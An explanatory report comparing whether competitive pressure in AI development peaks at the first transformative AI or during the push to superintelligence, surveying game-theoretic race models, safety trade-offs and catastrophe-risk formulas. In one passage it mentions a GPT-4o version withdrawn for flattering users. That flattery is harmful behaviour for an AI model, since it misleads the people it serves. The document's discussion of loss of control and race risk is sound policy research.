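# When the AI race is most intense: at the first transformative AI or during the push to superintelligence

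## What does it mean for an AI race to peak, and which two moments are compared?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading companies in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and the governments of the United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national strength. Each competitor is under pressure to spend more, move faster and skip precautions that a rival might skip. Race intensity is the strength of that pressure, and a race peaks when it is greatest.

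Some people expect the AI race to be most intense when the first AI able to transform the economy arrives. Others expect it to peak later, during the push from that AI to systems far beyond human ability. The timing of the peak affects when safety rules, inspections and agreements between rivals would have to be in place.

### The terms

*Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI that can change the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution, which means it performs at roughly human level in the most important work. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his examples is AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs. Readers tend to underestimate the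 size of this change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. The definition is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has said what it would take for such AI to cause change on that scale.

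*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work humans do, and many authors use the term for about the same threshold as TAI. OpenAI defines it as “a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work”. Keep the Future Human, a critique of the race, interprets that definition in blunt commercial terms, as a system that a company could use to replace office workers one for one.

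*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A system that surpassed human scientists in every field would qualify, but a chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not, because it can only play chess.

*AI-accelerated development* is the period between those thresholds, when AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. In a laboratory at this stage, AI agents might write the training code, run the experiments and pick the next ones to try. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones. If each generation of systems then speeds up work on the next, this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability.

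A *first-mover advantage* is whatever a competitor gains by arriving first instead of second. For instance, a company that sells the first reliable AI accountant may sign up most large customers before a rival's version appears six months later. Many first movers gain something without coming close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a level of advantage sufficient for complete world domination (summarised in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). A state might have one if its AI could find and destroy every rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers while blocking any attack in return. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the standard depends on the opposition, since a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that dominating rivals can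 be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

The comparison is between the arrival of the first transformative AI and the push to superintelligence, with a period of AI-accelerated development in between. People in late 2026 disagree about whether the first transformative AI is already here because some judge by what systems can do and others by whether there has been change on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who hold that AGI has arrived and points to the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering, but it also cites sceptics who stress that good ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

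### Three meanings of intensity

The simplest measures of a race's intensity are the money, staff and computing power ("compute") that competitors commit and the months they take between milestones. A stricter measure compares their actual pace with the pace they would choose together, since progress can be fast because the tools are good rather than because rivals are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this comparison in a model of the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. With illustrative inputs, three racing labs take 18 months to get from the first milestone to the second, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes into research.

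In the same model, the answer depends on how intensity is measured. Gan assumes that each racing lab always puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, so intensity measured by that share is flat and has no peak. But total compute doubles every six months, so the compute going into research grows eightfold over the 18 months. Better models also make research more productive, and the labs take 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale but only about three to cover the second. Intensity therefore peaks at the very end if it is measured by research compute or speed.

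Intensity can also mean how much safety competitors give up to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes each firm as dividing scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but delays arrival. The share spent on safety would be the natural measure, but outsiders seldom see it, so they rely on signs such as how long a model is tested before release. The policy researcher Miles Brundage uses that sign in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Companies' published accounts described external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He grants that more mature procedures explain some of the change. If they explained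 all of it, he argues, companies would also be fixing more of the known faults before release, and he cites as a counterexample OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. Written policy is another sign. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

Another aspect of the race is how willing rivals are to act against each other, by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or attacking outright. Known incidents give a rough count. Brundage lists a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of trade secrets from Google in 2024. The count is bound to be low, because thieves and hackers try to stay hidden. It may also be a poor measure of willingness, since a state may be ready to strike but never do so because the other side has nuclear weapons or no occasion arises. Analysts therefore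 consider what would lead a state to act. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think war would be much likelier if the rival's leading AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Official threats, war plans and spending on protecting data centres would be indirect evidence of willingness to act.

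These measures can peak at different times. Suppose that companies cut testing to a few days as the first TAI approaches, because large customers are about to choose a supplier. Two years later, a chip shortage holds spending level and government inspectors have made companies test for longer again, but military planners on both sides are studying strikes on each other's data centres. The sacrifice of safety has then already peaked, while willingness to attack is still rising. A claim that the race peaks at a certain date is therefore incomplete without a specified measure.

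### Why intensity is not the same as risk

A fierce race between developers of weak AI systems may do less harm than a mild race between developers of strong ones. Two companies that rush out chatbots that tend to flatter will annoy and mislead people, but two careful laboratories whose systems could each help a novice build a biological weapon may put far more lives at risk. Brundage expects cutting corners to do more damage as capability grows, and he observes that the best argument for the safety of a 2025 system was often that it was not capable enough to do much harm. That argument stops holding as systems improve, regardless of how intense the competition is.

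Gan writes the relation down. At any moment the rate at which a catastrophe threatens to occur, given that none has happened yet, is

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right]e^{-S}$$

where F is the capability of the best system, Ḟ is the speed at which capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use. The term k(F)Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Racing works through Ḟ, which it raises, and through S, which has less time to build up before each new level of capability. But F also matters on its own, and it keeps rising even if every competitor's effort stays exactly the same.

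In the baseline case, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. The average monthly hazard in those three months is 15 times that of the first 15 months, although the labs put the same share of compute into research throughout. Gan chose these figures as inputs, taking the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous the last months will be. They do show that risk can rise sharply while one reasonable measure of intensity stays constant.

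A slower race is not always safer, either. In Gan's model, if all the danger came from having a system in use, and that danger did not grow with capability, slowing down would only add months of exposure. The case for slowing down rests on what people learn in the extra time and on the danger of sudden jumps. So even if the final approach to superintelligence is the most dangerous time, it may not be when competitors push hardest.

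### The two views and the other possible answers

On the early-peak view, pressure is greatest around the arrival of the first TAI, because the rewards are within reach for the first time and nobody yet knows who will get them. According to *Keep the Future Human*, companies see trillions of dollars a year in replacing paid labour, and military leaders think the first country to reach AGI might gain a strategic advantage no one can overcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which whoever first achieves key capabilities gets a disproportionate reward, so one company's breakthrough leads others to rush out releases and cut evaluations short. Competitors who believe the first TAI will decide the contest have the most reason to take risks just before it arrives. Once someone has built it, a competitor that is behind may see less to gain from rushing, and a clear leader may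 be able to take more care.

On the late-peak view, the first TAI starts the decisive part of the contest. When AI systems do the research, a lead of a few months can become a wide gap in capability, so each month matters more than the last. The imagined prize also grows from a market to dominance over all rivals, and governments enter with powers that no company has. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the greatest risks come from a tight race between democratic and authoritarian states through the intelligence explosion, with each side abandoning caution for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues disagree with much of his advice, but they too think that fear of the winner gaining a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

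The race could also have two peaks, one among companies as the first TAI nears and another among states later. Doubts about whether states have properly begun racing make this somewhat more plausible. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The race could also plateau, because competitors may already be spending about as much as investors and chip factories allow, and there may be no abrupt transition to race towards. According to *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, the philosopher expects AI to take over AI research gradually, starting with coding and simple experiments, while people still choose which experiments are worth running.

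Finally, the race might ease as the danger becomes clear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In September 2026, Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing at all costs absurd given the stakes. But labs that call for restraint may not exercise it themselves. That summer, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Competitors may grow more afraid of the technology for quite some time before that outweighs their fear of each other.

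Few authors directly compare the arrival of TAI with the push to superintelligence. The closest comparison is a disagreement between two chapters of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot judge each other's progress and may miscalculate, and that a fast and fairly open race would be safer than a slow and secret one. Her claim is about danger between states rather than the intensity of the race, and it compares the approach to AGI with its arrival, not with what follows. Brundage answers that speed itself is the danger. But he expects the purely digital forms of both AGI and superintelligence by the end of 2027, which leaves little time between the two moments for intensity to change.

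*Slowing AI*, a short post on the last stretch before critical systems are deployed, concludes that extra time is, roughly, more valuable then than earlier, partly because better models help with safety research. It also notes that how "racing" works is unclear. Gan models much of the relevant period but holds effort constant throughout, so the model cannot show when effort would peak. Stating either view in full requires drawing on work about other questions, such as models with a single finish line, forecasts of automated research and the history of earlier arms races.

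## When do competitors give up the most safety, according to models with one finish line?

Most formal models of an AI race have a single finish line, reached when someone builds the decisive system. These models can't be used to compare an early threshold with a later one, but they can show what leads competitors to trade safety for speed on the way to any threshold. Researchers usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

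### A small lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

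A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can change a score by at most 1, so their effect on who wins depends on µ. If µ is 10, the most capable team wins most races whatever the teams do about safety. If µ is 0.5, a team can overtake any fully cautious rival by dropping its own precautions.

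Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain, εse/µ, equals the cost, ε/n, when

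$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with s capped at 1. Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between the two teams brings them back to full safety.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, s, which gives it a project worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/e without being overtaken. At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 means 80 percent. If the top two are tied, the leader takes no precautions.

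In this equilibrium the leader always wins but still gives up safety, because a close rival would overtake it if it were more careful. In this model, the leader gives up the most safety when the top two competitors are closest, whether that is early or late in the development of AI.

In some models, a wide gap between competitors can be more dangerous than a close race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone until it has caught up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarizes this work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A state that badly wants to stop its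 rival may risk deploying the unsafe technology because it is behind.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, because both choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both.

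A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. A team that can also see its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever a rival is close, even if both are strong. Full public knowledge can therefore be more dangerous than private knowledge, though it can be safer when enmity is low and capability counts for little.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was near the no-information case, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Developers are likely to learn these things as a threshold approaches and they see what works. If we treat the three cases as stages of one race, the danger in the example rises from zero to a third or more as developers learn, even if enmity and the number of teams stay the same.

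Emery-Xu and colleagues changed a crucial assumption, that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete and the chance that state i beats state j is

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

where k is capability minus safety, the e on the right is the mathematical constant rather than enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the better performer wins almost every time. At m = 6, an advantage of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of races.

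When luck plays a large part, cutting corners helps little, and at low decisiveness neither state gives up any safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that level, openness helps on balance because states that are far apart in capability learn that they are and compete less. Knowing neither state's capability remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

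Two cases from the Cold War illustrate the difference. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the United States, which could not check, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Washington that the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead, and Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme new priority. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

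Decisiveness can also rise during a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states tend to favour safety while progress is very uncertain and give it up as the route becomes clear, which is the closest that any result from these models comes to a timetable.

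Learning how far along a rival is differs from receiving its discoveries. In Gan's model of three labs, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs release findings late and leave things out. According to Gan, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. This supports openness, at least where the firms would prefer to go slowly.

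*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. The unsafe move also paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Later exploratory analysis found a robust tendency for players to choose an unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so. Players also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, but that effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. It fits the desperate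 laggard better than the leader in Armstrong's model, who cuts corners to stay in front. However, the risk was private, and each race ended at random after a minimum of five rounds, so players never saw a finish line approaching.

### How the chance of arrival affects restraint

The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race that lasts for many rounds. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. AGI may arrive in any round, and the game ends when it does. The model uses these quantities:

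- A is the value of reaching AGI first, and B is the value of coming second.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline pace gets there first against an accelerating rival. It is below 0.5. Countries on the same pace have equal chances.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if AGI arrives while at least one of them is accelerating.
- p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, so 1 − p is the chance that it does.
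- C is what each country earns from ordinary AI progress in a round without AGI if both keep to the baseline pace. F is what a country earns in such a round if it accelerates alone.

Suppose that each country picks a pace and keeps it. When AGI arrives, two restrained countries each expect 0.5A + 0.5B, whereas a country that has accelerated alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, is what acceleration gains at the finish. Before that there are on average p/(1 − p) rounds without AGI, and in each of them restraint earns C instead of F. Restraint is therefore the better reply to a restrained rival when

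$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl((0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\bigr) < C - F$$

In an invented example, A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3, c = 8 and C − F = 1. Acceleration raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the expected gain is 12, or 4 after subtracting the shared cost of 8. Restraint yields 1 in each round of waiting, so it is the better choice only if the expected wait is longer than four rounds.

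| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Expected earnings from restraint while waiting | Gain from acceleration at arrival | Better reply to a restrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4 | restraint |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | restraint |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | either |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4 | acceleration |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | acceleration |

Restraint can hold only while the chance of arrival in a round is below 20 percent. Above that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by accelerating, although both would prefer that neither did. Even below 20 percent, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

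The conclusion that pressure rises as AGI looks nearer assumes that competitors do better by accelerating in the round when AGI arrives and by holding back in the rounds before it. The second assumption is doubtful for a company that can win customers by releasing products sooner. Suppose instead that the shared cost is 16 and that a lone accelerator earns 1 more per round than a restrained country. Accelerating then loses 4 if AGI arrives that round and gains 1 if it doesn't. The country therefore accelerates while the chance of arrival is below 20 percent and holds back once it is higher, so pressure falls as AGI approaches.

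The 20 percent threshold also assumes that a restrained country never reacts when its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues consider a variant in which both countries start at the baseline pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose a round without AGI earns each country 3 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate, while a lone accelerator earns 2. With the other figures as in the table, neither country gains by accelerating first until the chance of arrival reaches about 71 percent. The threat deters acceleration only if each country can tell when the other has sped up, which is one reason Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

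The chance of arrival also stays the same from round to round, so the table compares different races rather than following one race as its finish gets closer. The paper suggests letting this chance change as an extension. That could make the pressure start earlier, because a threat to retaliate after restraint collapses deters nobody if both countries can foresee the round in which it will collapse. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the standard result is that both sides defect from the beginning.

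The distance to the finish also matters in another family of models. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures use up resources and move more slowly, while those who ignore them move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their own gains. According to the summary of findings in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), companies that ignore safety win when supremacy is achievable soon, but when it is a long way off, they win only if the risk is low.

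### When a pause becomes rational

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, puts the finish line at superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and one may have a lead of Δ. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −L. W is the size of the winner's advantage. L can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than any defeat, which was impossible in the Armstrong model. A state that pauses and wins does so safely. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, but if that state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

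The outcome falls into one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.
- In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable.

Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level because sprinting then changes their chances of winning the most. When chance plays only a small role (σ = 0.1, where σ measures that role), a state level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing while the rival pauses. A state that is 0.5 behind raises its chance from under 1 percent to about 3 percent.

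According to the formulas in the appendix, the worst case is a small lead rather than exact parity. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two level states can sustain a joint pause once L exceeds 1.6, but with a lead of about 0.13, Preemption lasts until L reaches 3.1. A laggard would seldom win if it paused, so most of the races it wins are ones it would otherwise have lost. It therefore races even if the leader pauses, and the leader then has to race too. Once the lead passes about 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does.

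States have more reason to race when the outcome depends less on luck. If σ, which measures how much luck decides the winner, rises from 0.1 to 0.2, two evenly matched states can agree to pause once L reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, because sprinting gives a less reliable advantage. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues (σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10). Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the formula does not quite capture that, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. A real chance that superintelligence is impossible would need a separate term.

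Racing brings extra victories but turns some victories into catastrophes, so a pause is rational when the harm from losing control (L) is large enough to outweigh the extra victories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's comparison between moving and waiting. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a state's own caution makes a catastrophe less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, since a cautious winner does not cause a catastrophe. In the RAND model it does only if the rival is cautious too, because one accelerating country is enough to inflict the full harm on both.

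The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. The authors cite a median estimate of around 5 percent for human extinction, and they report that between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about as bad. But these are estimates for advanced AI in general, and the model needs the extra danger from a state that races instead of pausing. The formulas show how much depends on the number. For two level states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they give:

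| Chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | L at which a joint pause becomes stable | L at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

If states put L at 2, the outcome depends on the assumed risk. At 15 percent a joint pause is possible, but at 5 percent both states must race. Counterintuitively, a greater danger also makes it harder for a state to pause alone. This is because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained, so a state that takes a 30 percent risk gets twice the head start of one that takes a 15 percent risk. If the speed gained stayed at its 15 percent level, a 30 percent risk would lower the last threshold to 3.1. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on how much speed a given risk adds, which the surveys don't measure.

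### Where the finish line puts the peak

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman place the finish line at the first powerful AI, the RAND paper places it at AGI, and Roussel and colleagues place it at superintelligence. In each model, the competitors give up safety to reach that line. A change in their beliefs is enough to move it. In the RAND example, suppose both countries think the decisive contest is for superintelligence, so that reaching AGI second is worth 70 instead of 40. Accelerating towards AGI then gains 6 and loses 8, so neither country is tempted to break a joint restraint. If they think reaching superintelligence first is worth at least 60 more than reaching it second, with the other figures unchanged, they are tempted to break restraint in that contest instead.

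That calculation leaves out any help that an early lead gives in the later contest, and including it requires a model with both an early prize and a final one. Still, the models with one finish line suggest that pressure to give up safety should be higher at whichever threshold has closer rivals, a clearer route, and a winner's advantage that looks larger compared with the harm from losing control.

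Some of these conditions could change when the first transformative AI arrives. If its builder's lead grew from 0.1 to 0.6 while enmity stayed at 1, the leader in Armstrong's model would raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.6, and a shrinking lead would lower it. If reaching superintelligence mostly required running more automated research, the race would stay decisive. If it required ideas that nobody had yet, luck would matter more and cutting corners would help less. Fear of losing control might grow as systems improve, and Roussel and colleagues think it has been growing since 2023, but the expected prize might grow too.

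In a model with one finish line, competitors also cannot discover that they were wrong about which threshold was decisive. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which their model excludes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine part of this problem by letting the loser's precautions, as well as the winner's, affect the chance of disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and the expected risk rises. A race in which the losers keep building could therefore be more dangerous than one that ends when the first competitor finishes, although this version still gives the only prize to whoever crosses the line first.

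## How is effort divided when there is an early prize and a final one?

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled races with a milestone along the way, mostly as contests between firms for a patent. A firm makes a preliminary discovery and then turns it into a product, and the first to finish collects the main reward. Developers who reach transformative AI on the way to superintelligence are in a similar position. The models include effort, meaning what competitors spend to go faster, but not safety.

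### Why a competitor that falls behind may give up

The first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how a tiny lead can end a race. Two firms do research at a fixed pace, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is worth enough to repay one firm's research but not both firms'. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out at once, even though it could still have won the patent by luck.

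The late starter drops out because both firms can foresee that it would have to quit later, so it has no reason to spend anything now. If both kept going, the early starter would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever its rival did. It would never quit after that, and the late starter would have to because it would still face an expected loss.

The argument fails if the follower can jump ahead, either through a lucky breakthrough or because the leader learns of its progress too late to respond. In a second model with such a delay, firms advance by zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. Two firms that are level with four steps to go both take double steps, spend 6 each and have an even chance of the patent. If one firm is two steps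 behind, it quits, and the leader covers its last four steps one at a time for a total of 4. A firm only one step behind sometimes takes double steps and sometimes quits, so the leader sometimes has to take double steps too.

Halving the delay in observing a rival's progress halves the gap at which the follower gives up. A laboratory that can hide six months of progress might therefore stay in a race it would leave if its rival could watch it week by week.

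*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that in a race without luck or delays, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. But a laggard in these models quits because it can't expect to recover its costs. An AI company that can sell the second-best model, or a state that fears being dominated, has other reasons to continue.

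### Why level races are the fiercest

Once luck plays a part, followers often stay in. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, worked through a race with two equally difficult stages and a reward only at the end. Each firm chooses a speed p, the rate at which it is likely to complete its current stage, and pays a cost c(p) that rises more and more steeply. It increases its speed until

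$$c'(p) = \text{value after a breakthrough} - \text{value now}$$

where c′(p) is the cost of a little more speed.

This gain is largest when both firms are in the final stage, because a breakthrough then turns an uncertain contest into a victory. A firm that is ahead gains less because its lead is already worth something, and one that is behind gains less because a breakthrough only brings it level.

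The equations are easy to solve if the cost is p², there are no fixed costs, and future rewards are not discounted. The table shows each firm's spending rate under these assumptions, with the rate at the start set to 100.

| State of the race | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 100 | 100 |
| A has finished the first stage, B has not | 112 | 49 |
| Level in the final stage | 346 | 346 |

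With these costs, the follower draws level in only about 40 percent of races. In the rest, the leader finishes before the follower catches up, so the fiercest period never comes. Even so, the two firms together can expect to spend about 1.7 times as much after the first breakthrough as before it.

Grossman and Shapiro proved that firms that are level always compete harder in the final stage than at the start. How the firms respond when one pulls ahead depends on the costs and the prize. In their simulations, the leader sped up in most cases where the follower stayed in the race, and the follower never sped up.

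They also considered the leader licensing its intermediate result to the follower, which would move both firms straight to the state of fiercest competition. Leaks, published methods and staff who change employers could have the same effect on AI developers without the leader's consent.

A patent on the intermediate result does the opposite, because it forces the loser of the first stage out of the race. In simulations where the patent left the firms' combined profits after the first breakthrough unchanged, competition was more intense at the start because the firms were competing for the whole reward in the first stage.

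*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model in a laboratory experiment and found that people followed it only loosely. Level competitors invested more near the end, but investment rose with progress in general, so being level may have had little to do with it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and wide gaps did not turn the race into a monopoly. These results make the theoretical prediction that laggards give up less certain.

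### Prizes along the way

In the patent models, a preliminary discovery is valuable only as a step towards the final reward, but transformative AI would be worth a great deal even if nobody ever built superintelligence. Konrad and Kovenock (2006) studied races in which each stage can carry its own prize in *Multi-battle contests*. Two players fight a series of battles, and the first to win a set number takes the final prize. The player that makes more effort wins each battle, and neither can recover the effort it made. Luck plays no part once they have chosen how much effort to make. The table gives their combined expected effort in one battle when the final prize is worth 100 to each.

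| Gap between the players | No prize per battle | Prize of 10 per battle | Laggard's chance of winning the battle, with the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 110 | 50% |
| One win apart | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5% |
| Two or more wins apart | 0 | 10 | 50% |

When players are level, they can expect to put effort worth the full value of the final prize into a single battle. Without battle prizes, the winner of that battle wins all the others unopposed. The laggard could draw level by winning the next battle but doesn't try, because a level battle takes so much effort that reaching it is worth nothing on average.

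A prize for each battle keeps the laggard competing. If it is one win behind, it fights only for the battle prize of 10, while the leader also fights to protect its claim to the final prize of 100, so the leader usually wins. If the laggard is further behind, the next battle barely changes who will take the final prize, so both players fight only for the 10, on equal terms.

If victory takes two wins, total effort is 110 in the first battle and 5.5 in the second. A third battle happens only if the laggard wins the second, which it does 4.5 percent of the time. Effort peaks early here, whereas it peaked late in the example based on Grossman and Shapiro's equations. The main difference is that the follower in that example has a good chance of catching up, while here the first winner almost always keeps its lead.

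Economists have also applied this kind of contest to AGI. In one such model, team i invests x and its rival invests y, and team i's chance of building the dominant system is

$$\frac{a\,x}{b + x + y}$$

where a is the highest chance that its technology allows and b reflects the difficulty of the research. Each team maximises its chance of winning, provided that it doesn't expect to lose money. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, the team with the highest value of a/c − b invests that amount and the others stay out. With a = 0.4, b = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, the strongest team invests 3.

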